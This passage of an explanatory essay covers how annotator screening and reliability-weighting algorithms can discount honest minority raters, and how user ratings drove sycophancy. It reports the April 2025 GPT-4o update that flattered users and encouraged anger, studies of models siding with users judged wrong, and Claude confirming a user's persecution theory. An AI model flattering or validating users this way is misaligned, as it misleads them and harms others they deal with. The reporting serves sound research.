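Here $p_i$ is the share of a person's answers that go to option $i$. Someone who always picks the same option has an entropy of 0. With three options, someone whose answers split 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of about 1.3, and someone who clicks at random has close to the maximum of 1.58. Most of the real spammers had about the same entropy as honest raters, and those who stood out had unusually low entropy, apparently because they kept clicking the same answer.

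The researchers also replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. All three methods worked well when the simulated spammers answered at random, but when they always gave the most common answer, only MACE caught them, and only on DICES.

### How a minority view can look like carelessness

Suppose most raters find 20 out of 100 comments offensive. One careful rater agrees about those 20, but also objects to 30 comments that the others take as compliments. A spammer answers "not offensive" every time without reading anything. The careful rater agrees with the majority on 70 comments and the spammer agrees on 80, so a cutoff of 75% keeps the spammer and removes the careful rater. (OpenAI's writing test would probably have caught the spammer, but it wouldn't have saved her.)

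Cohen's kappa corrects for the fact that "not offensive" is usually a safe guess. Chance alone would give the careful rater 50% agreement and the spammer 80%, so their scores are

$$\kappa_{\text{careful}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.4 \qquad \kappa_{\text{spammer}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0$$

That puts them in the right order. But suppose she also considers the original 20 comments harmless banter. Her agreement then falls to 50% and her kappa to about −0.32, below the spammer's, even though she has read every comment carefully. Her score doesn't show why she differs from the others.

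CrowdTruth reduces the penalty for disagreeing on divisive items, but that doesn't help an annotator who disagrees alone much either. If everyone else thinks a remark is a compliment, the item doesn't look divisive, and she gets nearly the full penalty.

Screening can also reduce a whole group's influence without anyone intending it. Suppose 10% of applicants share the careful rater's view, and 40% of them pass the agreement test, compared with 80% of everyone else. Their share of the people hired is

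$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 5.3\%$$

The test has roughly halved their influence, even though everyone the company hired counts equally.

### Raters with lived experience

Some remarks that strike most people as compliments can offend the people they are about. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, studied this with ableist comments, meaning comments that are prejudiced against disabled people. They collected 175 such comments and 25 others, mostly from social media. In the United States, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten of them for toxicity and ableism, from 1 to 10. Four AI models, all older than today's best, rated every comment. These are the average scores for the ableist comments:

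| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |

The researchers also tested three toxicity classifiers, programs that websites use to find abusive comments. These gave much lower scores, averaging between 3.3 and 4.0.

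Disabled people and the models disagreed about some comments much more than the averages show, in both directions. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Another comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people gave it 1.33 for ableism because it defended people with dwarfism, but Claude gave it 6.6. A website that relied on the models' scores could leave up the first comment and remove the second.

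Replacing non-disabled raters with disabled ones raised the scores by about a point, so the labels depend on whom a company asks. The averages can't show that the AI models were wrong, because there is no independent measure of how ableist a comment is. Calling the higher scores better requires a further argument, for example that disabled people know more about how such remarks affect them. The choice of comments may also have influenced the results. The researchers searched for posts in which disabled people had called out ableist remarks, so it isn't surprising that other disabled people rated those remarks as harmful.

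The raters' explanations are better evidence, because some contain facts that anyone can check. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. A disabled rater explained that many legally blind people still have some sight. Claude replied only that the comment treated disabilities as mutually exclusive or all alike. A company that collected only scores would have missed the rater's correction.

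Disabled people also disagree with one another. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, compared how 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated 100 comments for ableism on a scale from 0 to 10. American raters gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an average of 5.28, while Indian raters gave it 1.63 and often saw such remarks as encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" got 0.67 from the Americans, who thought it rude to anyone, disabled or not, and 8.13 from the Indians, some of whom connected it with the fear of being a burden. Many Indian raters thought that telling someone to lose weight to relieve their pain was good health advice, but American raters found the comment ableist and very rude.

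Pooling these two groups and filtering by agreement would be more likely to remove the Indian raters, because there were fewer of them. A project can therefore hire disabled people and still exclude some of their experience.

Comparisons with AI models also go out of date quickly. In the earlier study, Gemini gave ableist comments much lower ratings than disabled Americans did. In the later one, a newer Gemini gave them an average of 9.32, compared with 6.47 from disabled Americans and 6.97 from disabled Indians, and the other three American models also gave higher ratings than both groups. The scales and comments weren't identical, but it no longer seems right to say that AI models generally underrate ableism. Phutane and Vashistha treat the Indian raters' scores as the "ground truth" for assessing the models. That is reasonable for a system that will serve disabled people in India, but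 it depends on a decision about whom to serve, which can't be derived from the data.

### Checks that don't depend on agreement

A company can check whether people are doing the work without checking whether they share the majority's opinions. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using, alongside people's answers, other evidence such as test questions, the time people take and their previous work.

A test question should have an answer that no attentive person would dispute. For example, a company could hide an instruction to choose "unsure" in a long text. It shouldn't use a gold-standard label for whether a remark is offensive, because that would again test agreement with the test's designers. Honest people sometimes fail attention tests, so a single failure is weak evidence against someone.

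Timing checks are useful because nobody can read two long answers in three seconds, whatever their opinion of the answers. These checks won't catch someone who leaves the page open without reading it and then clicks. A minimum time does little harm to honest raters, but a maximum would penalise slow readers, people who use screen readers, and patients who have to lie down halfway through.

Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, catches people who click at random. But someone who always answers "not offensive" is consistent, so repetition misses the spammers who stood out in Fleisig and colleagues' data. Including a few plainly abusive comments would catch them, since an attentive person would rate at least some of those comments offensive.

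A rater's record with previous clients can reveal a history of fraud, but it can also pass on those clients' mistakes. If they rejected a careful rater's work because she disagreed with the majority, she will look unreliable to the next client too.

Pasted AI answers are harder to detect. The chatbot can probably answer the test questions, and the rater can wait a plausible time before replying. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, which may even count in their favour. The company pays for a human rating but gets an AI one, and learns nothing about what the rater thinks. Copying is less useful when the question is about something the chatbot has no information about, such as what the rater managed to do on their last bad day, though the chatbot can still make up an answer.

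None of these checks is enough alone, and Fleisig and colleagues didn't test how well they work in combination. But each gives a company a reason, independent of a rater's opinions, to distrust that rater's work. If the careful rater passes them and still agrees with the majority on only 70 comments out of 100, the company should read the other 30 before deciding that she is the problem.

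## How algorithms estimate whom to believe

A company can estimate how reliable a rater is and give her ratings a matching credibility weight, instead of just keeping or removing her. But to estimate her reliability it needs to know the right answers, and finding those requires knowing which raters are reliable.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way out of this circle for patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against the truth. The manual for Stan, a statistics program, describes their original task as coding what doctors said about patients' histories. The method starts with a guess and improves it:

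1. Guess the true answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against these guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with better scores.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the answers no longer change.

Suppose one rater in a large group agrees with the first guesses 90% of the time, and two others agree 60% of the time. In step 3, each vote counts in proportion to the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, which is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ for her and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$ for each of the others. On a question that only these three answered, the other two may have outvoted her at first, but now her answer wins. Her score then rises and theirs fall, because the guesses have moved towards her. (The full method works with probabilities rather than outright guesses, but the effect is similar.)

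The method also handles raters whose errors mostly go one way. For each rater, it keeps a table of how often they give each possible answer when a particular answer is true. Suppose a doctor records loss of appetite for 25% of the patients who have it, roughly the rate in the cancer trials, and for 5% of those who don't. The odds that a patient has lost her appetite rise fivefold if he records it but fall by only about a fifth if he doesn't. An algorithm that has learned this table will therefore give little weight to a blank in his notes when a patient reports that she isn't eating.

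### One expert against four patients

A fairly small error in estimating someone's reliability can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a company wants to know whether people with severe back pain can usually start a certain exercise programme on a bad day. An expert says they can, and four patients say they can't. The expert is right 90% of the time on such questions, so her odds of being right are 9 to 1. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and each person's errors are independent of the others', the combined odds in favour of the expert's answer are 9 divided by the product of the four patients' odds of being right.

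If the system puts the patients' reliability at 0.6, each patient's odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the odds for A are

$$\frac{9}{1.5^4} \approx 1.78$$

That makes A 64% likely, so the expert wins. But if the patients' true reliability is 0.8, each patient's odds are 4, and the odds for A are

$$\frac{9}{4^4} \approx 0.035$$

That makes A only 3% likely. The verdict changes when the patients' estimated reliability passes about 0.63, even if the five answers stay the same.

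People who are right 80% of the time can end up with a score of 0.6 if the answer key is faulty. Suppose the company grades patients against gold-standard labels that are right only two-thirds of the time, and the errors in the labels are independent of the patients' errors. Then the patients match the labels on $0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 60\%$ of questions. An expert who shares the blind spots of whoever wrote the labels will look better than she is.

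The calculation can also give the patients too much weight. If all four got their answer from the same website, they should count as one witness, and the odds for A rise to 9/4, a probability of 69%. Multiplying everyone's odds together makes sense only if people make their mistakes independently. The same problem would arise with specialists who all learned from the same textbook.

### From right answers to preferences

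A rater who compares two chatbot answers isn't just sorting them into right and wrong, because one may be slightly better or much better. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, therefore combined reliability estimates with scores for the items that people compare. Their method, Crowd-BT, builds on the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\Delta r$ for the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. The probability that a particular rater picks A is then

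$$q\,\sigma(\Delta r) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the rater reports the preference that the scores imply, rather than its opposite. This is the correctness form.

The trust-scaled form is simpler. It multiplies the gap by a number $\alpha$ for each rater:

$$\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta r)$$

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, used it to rank items from noisy comparisons. In both forms, an algorithm estimates the scores and the raters' reliabilities together, and what it learns from a rater's choice of A depends on the value it has given her:

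| Correctness form | Trust-scaled form | Effect of the rater choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| $q = 1$ | $\alpha$ positive | Raises A's score relative to B's |
| $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ | $\alpha = 0$ | None |
| $q = 0$ | $\alpha$ negative | Raises B's score relative to A's |

The two forms describe different kinds of unreliability. A rater with a $q$ of 0.9 reports the opposite of her preference 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, like someone who sometimes presses the wrong key. A rater with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 makes more mistakes when the answers are close in quality. She picks the better answer 62% of the time when it is one point ahead and 95% of the time when it is six points ahead.

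Both forms use the same $\Delta r$ for every rater. They can represent differences in how well raters report the gap between two answers, but they cannot represent raters who want different things.

### How well the estimates work

The clearest tests use questions whose answers researchers can look up. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that Crowd-BT needs some gold-standard labels to start. Their method uses the trust-scaled form, with values between −1 and 1, and learns the scores and the raters' reliabilities together without those labels. They tested it on about 250,000 judgements of which of two photographed people was older. It ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a Bradley–Terry model that weighted all raters equally. For judgements of which reading passage was harder, it ordered 69.6% of pairs correctly, compared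 with 70.0% for Crowd-BT and 68.0% for equal weighting.

These gains are small, perhaps partly because the creators of the photograph data had already removed workers who failed easy questions. The advantage became large when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of all workers. Methods that estimate reliability held up well, while equal weighting got much worse. So reliability estimates seem to help most when much of the data is bad, and to make little difference when most people are doing the job properly.

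Chatbot answers have no published age or reading level to check against, so a reliability estimate has to rest on agreement with other raters, with the model, or with both. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the correctness form to language models and update the chatbot and the reliabilities together. The chatbot's current preferences therefore help to determine whom it learns from. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks A, but the chatbot as trained so far gives A only a 5% chance of being the better answer. The probability that her rating is correct comes out as

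$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

Training then aims for a chatbot that gives A a 32% chance of being better, whereas ordinary training would push it all the way towards A. The algorithm also sets each rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities over all her ratings, so a rater who often disagrees with the chatbot loses credibility.

It can be reasonable for RE-PO to treat a label as probably wrong. In one case, the instructions asked for a single number, and the answer marked as better gave the number but then went on to a series of unrelated problems. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that this label was correct. Cao and colleagues also tested the method on MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 people. The win rate of a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, rose from 36.7% to 41.1% against a fixed set of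 reference answers. An AI model judged the answers, and the win rate was corrected for length. The estimated reliability was high for most raters and much lower for a minority, whom Cao and colleagues describe as noisy. But the estimates would look much the same if some of these people had read carefully and preferred something else.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref's helpfulness ratings, with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). They also gave less weight in training to comparisons on which the more reliable raters disagreed. Their chatbots usually did better than those trained on simple averages, although a few scores fell slightly. Many of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few comparisons, so those reliability scores mostly reflected a lack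 of data.

Huang and colleagues' results on their other dataset, HelpSteer2, give further reason to doubt that the gains came from finding the right people to believe. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which rating, so they used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, and "rater 3" was whoever came third. The method still improved most results. It may have picked up real differences between the positions, as they argue. But it also classified many more comparisons as ties (32% instead of 12% on HelpSteer2, and 29% instead of 12% on MultiPref) and left them out of the training. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from dropping contested comparisons, although Huang and colleagues found that dropping the comparisons on which raters had felt least confident helped less than their full method.

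### Reversing a single comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a weight for each comparison instead of each person. The formula is again the correctness form, with the comparison's weight $w$ in place of $q$. At a weight of 1, training treats the rating as correct. At ½ the rating has no effect, and at 0 training treats the reverse of the rating as correct. A penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the rating clearly enough. If the contradiction is very strong, the weight can drop to 0.

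In simulations where raters had reversed only clear-cut comparisons, the method found 95% of the reversed ones and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. It was much less precise with a real language model. Luo and colleagues took 19,852 comparisons of chatbot answers and flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. At best, only half of the ratings the method flagged were ones the researchers had flipped, so it was sensible that in these runs it reduced the weight of suspect ratings instead of reversing them. As the share of flipped labels rose, the win rate against a chatbot trained on the original labels fell from 46% to 35% with ordinary training but stayed between 53% and 55% with reliability weights.

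Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one rating per comparison. Suppose an ideal detector knows the true gap $d$ between two answers, and a rating is as likely to be reversed as not. It will still misclassify the rating with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

The modeled probability of choosing the worse answer is 27% when the two answers' scores differ by one point and about 5% when they differ by three. When the scores are close, a sincere choice of the slightly worse answer looks just like a mistake.

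### Why the majority has to be right

The trust-scaled form depends only on the product of $\alpha$ and $\Delta r$. If you reverse the sign of every score and every trust value, the products don't change, so neither do the predictions. The ratings therefore fit equally well whether most raters are trustworthy and the answers they like are good, or most raters are consistently wrong and the few who disagree with them are right. The correctness form has the same problem, because you can reverse the sign of every score and replace each $q$ with $1 - q$. More ratings of the same kind can't show which explanation is true.

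Every method needs an assumption that doesn't come from the ratings. Crowd-BT uses gold-standard labels. Luo and colleagues start with an ordinary fit that treats every label as reliable, and Cao and colleagues start with reliabilities of at least 0.5 and a chatbot that is already fairly good.

The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) starts by trusting every rater equally and giving every option the same score, so the first step of training is roughly a headcount. The researchers tested it with simulated raters, some reliable, some random and some opposed, meaning that they consistently preferred the worse option. The scores came out the right way round in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one opposed rater, and backwards every time with one reliable rater and three opposed ones. The researchers then tried every possible mixture of ten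 raters. The method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

When the majority is right, inverting the opposed raters' choices can be very effective. Hosseini and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots, including an arm that had to sweep an object into a hole. With one rater in four opposed, the arm succeeded about 85% of the time. Two of the three rival methods learned almost nothing, and the third succeeded about half as often. An opposed rater was often more useful than a random one, because choices that are always wrong are informative if you know they are always wrong. In one comparison, a simulated walking robot scored 263 points after training on 500 ratings, and 533 when an opposed rater replaced one of the random ones.

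### When a minority looks like an adversary

Suppose seven of ten raters want a chatbot to encourage people in pain to keep moving, and three want it to help them rest without guilt. All ten are honest, careful and consistent. The algorithm must fit one set of scores to all ten raters, and the best fit follows the seven and gives the three negative trust. From then on, whenever one of the three chooses an answer about resting, the algorithm raises the score of the other answer.

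This does the three more harm than removing them would, because their ratings don't just disappear but count in favour of the majority's answer.

The effect could be worse on questions that only the minority answers. In Hosseini and colleagues' robot experiments, each rater judged different examples, and each rater's trust value applied to everything they judged. If the three are the only raters who have lived with severe pain, the company might send them all the questions about flare-ups. It could then learn the reverse of what they said, even though no one had disagreed with them about flare-ups.

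Opposed raters fare worse when they are consistent. Hosseini and colleagues also simulated an opposed rater who behaved like a reliable one half or three-quarters of the time. The algorithm gave this rater a trust value near zero or slightly above it, and so mostly ignored the ratings. It inverted the ratings only of raters who were steadily opposed. When a company asks the same person twice, a consistent answer is a reason to believe her, but here consistency leads the algorithm to treat her answer as evidence for the opposite.

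Complete inversion is probably rare among real raters, because it requires someone to disagree with the fitted scores more often than not. The careful rater who objected to 30 comments that others took as compliments still agreed with them on the other 70. Dawid and Skene's method would put her reliability at around 0.7. Her vote would then count about 39% as much as that of someone who agrees with the majority 90% of the time, including on the 30 comments where she had noticed something. So a minority's votes are usually discounted rather than reversed. But a method that weights each comparison separately could accept her 70 agreements in full and discount or reverse only her 30 objections, even though she agrees with the others most of the time.

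Researchers can reply that they built these methods for tasks with a single intended goal. The object is supposed to end up in the hole, and a rater who consistently prefers the opposite has probably misunderstood something, such as whether 1 is the best or the worst score. Reversing her ratings recovers what she meant and treats her more fairly than taking them literally. Hosseini and colleagues say that inversion is appropriate only when raters share an underlying objective, and that it could otherwise override valid minority preferences.

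The reply works for robots and photographs, but it is weaker for chatbots, where raters often have no single goal in common. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", by which they mean a way of combining conflicting ratings into one signal, not a single objectively correct answer. But a rater's "reliability" then measures how close she is to the combined view, and a low score is no evidence that she made mistakes. Huang and colleagues also list raters' cultural backgrounds, alongside their ability and attention, as a source of differences in reliability. If a rater prefers a gentler answer because of how people speak to the sick where she comes from, the calculation can't distinguish her preference from careless clicking.

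None of these methods has been tested on people known to hold different values. Hosseini and colleagues simulated all their raters. Luo and colleagues simulated their data or flipped labels at random, and Shejole and colleagues chose questions with a known answer. Huang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used real people's ratings of chatbot answers, which probably include some differences in what people want. But they measured success by how often an AI judge preferred the finished chatbot. They didn't find out what the low-scoring raters wanted, or whether the chatbot suited those people less well. How often these methods discount a coherent minority in practice is therefore unknown.

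A company could instead fit several sets of scores, one for each group of raters who want similar things. But it would need rankings of three or more answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that choices between two answers can't reveal the mix of preferences behind them when raters differ. A company can also ask the raters with low scores why they chose as they did, which none of these algorithms does.

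### A separate estimate for each question

Even where there is a right answer, a single score per person is crude. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes modelling what raters know and can judge. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match what she would really want. In the paper's example, reward models without this adjustment give too much weight to an answer's length and to agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is true, partly because raters can't always check the facts. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

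Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time on questions about medication and each of the four patients 55%, while on questions about bad days the expert is right 60% of the time and each patient 80%. If all four patients disagree with the expert, the chance that the expert is right is about 80% on medication and less than 1% on bad days. If each person instead gets a single score that averages the two, the expert has 0.75 and each patient 0.675, and the estimated chance that the expert is right is 14% on both kinds of question. The company would then wrongly side with the patients about medication, and would be less sure than it should be that they are right about bad days.

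Separate estimates need more data, because each is based on fewer ratings. Suppose a patient who is right about bad days 80% of the time answers only ten questions about them. She has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right by bad luck, which would give her a score of 0.6 or lower even if the company knew the right answers.

Researchers have tried both learning these differences and setting them in advance. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and others (2025) learned from the ratings how each rater's expertise varied with the situation, but assumed that nobody was opposed and used a trusted set of examples to choose the final model. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) set their simulated raters' expertise themselves and left estimating it for later work. A company could also decide beforehand that patients count for more on questions about bad days and specialists on questions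 about drug doses. That would avoid the problem of small samples, but the designers would have to judge who knows what, and they could underrate patients just as an algorithm can.

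## When users' ratings and expert judgement conflict

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that gave users' ratings more influence. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger, which researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI had to reverse it within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, many users demanded the old one back, and some said it had helped them in ways that experts didn't see. Their protest is a reason to trust users' ratings more than the flattery alone would suggest.

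### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, such as better use of memory, together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

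OpenAI gave no figures, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the candid answer leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.5$. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, so training now rewards flattery even though nobody's opinion has changed.

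Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the new version anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

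OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The expert testers were model designers who knew the company's written principles well, not doctors or psychologists, so in Coyne's terms they were extending the designers' judgement. They sensed that the model had departed from what OpenAI wanted, which is different from knowing what is good for users. Users had helped to cause the problem, but they also helped to uncover it, because their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching in the two days before it acted.

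OpenAI proposed two different remedies. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of May 2 relied more on experts. OpenAI said it would take hands-on testing more seriously, test for sycophancy before launches, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if users' ratings looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, but no longer mentioned long-term satisfaction among its planned changes. Asking users again later and letting experts overrule them would both have reduced the influence of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but only the first lets users make the final judgement.

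### Advice that people like and that may serve them badly

GPT-4o was an unusually obvious case, but milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

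The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, which either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned these people to a model instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or to one instructed to treat them as the opposite.

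The table gives the effect of approval compared with criticism, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

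When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. In the second experiment, people rated replies more highly when told that a human had written them, but those who believed a reply came from an AI were still influenced by it.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so the experiments don't show how a balanced reply would have done. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, the researchers asked about ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows how many of these people had something to apologise for. The preference was also modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, but training can magnify small preferences, so it would still matter if a company rewarded it.

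Knowing about flattery in general doesn't seem to help people recognise it. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet participants described the approving model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

Advice also affects people other than the user who rates it. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to his sister, he may be happy with the advice both now and in a year, but his sister doesn't get to rate it. His authority over his own life doesn't extend to hers, which is a reason to limit the influence of users' ratings even when those ratings are sincere and stable.

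Conversations outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by whether they could give people false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory that people were persecuting him. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote messages to a partner that the user appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

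Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average when the text suggested that people had already acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgements, but above average when it suggested that they had already adopted false beliefs.

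Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. That may be right, but the researchers inferred what had happened from the conversation itself and didn't ask anyone twice. One common sign was the user expressing regret, such as by writing "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. People who regret something will naturally rate it badly, so part of the drop in approval follows from how the researchers identified these cases. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would probably not have been counted.

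The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem and is more worrying. People who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain. Waiting for their considered opinion won't help unless they find out in the meantime.

The same study tested a preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write 3,600 prompts, and kept the 360 most likely to lead a chatbot into these behaviours. They generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The share of harmful choices changed little when there were more answers to choose from. So the preference model didn't show the clear bias found in users' raw ratings, but it did little to reduce harmful answers either.

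### Standards written by experts

Developers can avoid relying on users' reactions by asking experts to say in advance what a good answer contains. OpenAI did this for health with 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, to create HealthBench, a test it published in May 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own checklist, and the checklists contain 48,562 different criteria. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the answer's total divided by the most it could have earned.

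OpenAI checked these decisions on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, such as telling someone in an emergency to get help. Physicians judged whether particular answers met the criteria, and OpenAI compared each physician's verdicts, and GPT-4.1's, with those of other physicians. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did in five of the seven types of conversation. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria much as a doctor would, but not that the criteria are right or that each has the right number of points.

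The points are a kind of credibility weight. Suppose a checklist for the back-pain question gives 7 points for recommending gradual exercise, 5 for suggesting a medication review and 3 for advice that someone could follow on a bad day. Answer A scores 3 out of 15, or 20%, and answer B scores 12, or 80%. Raising the last criterion to 10 points would give A 45% and B 55%. Patients might well want that change, but in HealthBench physicians wrote the criteria and set the points. Even when a criterion concerns whether a layperson would understand an answer, a physician judges this on the layperson's behalf, so the judgement is a proxy report.

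OpenAI later took a similar approach to emotional conversations. In October 2025 it announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers about psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Under its rules on reliance, a chatbot should support people's relationships with other people and avoid encouraging an exclusive attachment to itself. Clinicians who graded the same answers agreed 71% to 77% of the time, about the same as the 73% agreement among the contractors OpenAI had screened for InstructGPT, though the tasks were different.

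The clinicians judged that an updated version of GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o, gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. There is a strong case for following their judgement on suicide and psychosis, because a mistake can be fatal and someone in crisis may be unable to judge the advice. It is harder to decide whether to follow them on emotional reliance, because clinicians see people whose attachments have become unhealthy and rarely meet those who talk to a chatbot every evening and are fine.

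### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people wanted it, since free users couldn't choose it.

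In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the protest. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, which a change of model disrupted. Others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice was a major reason individual complaints became a collective protest about users' rights. In posts and press interviews, people also said that GPT-4o had helped them through grief, illness or isolation, and objected to experts who treated their attachment as a symptom.

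These are first-person reports based on long experience of the model, unlike a thumbs-up given after one reply. But they come from people who felt strongly enough to post, so they can't show how common such benefits were. Distress at losing something also doesn't prove that it was doing any good, since people who quit smoking often feel distress too.

The closest experimental evidence concerns warmth in chatbots generally. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes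 every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

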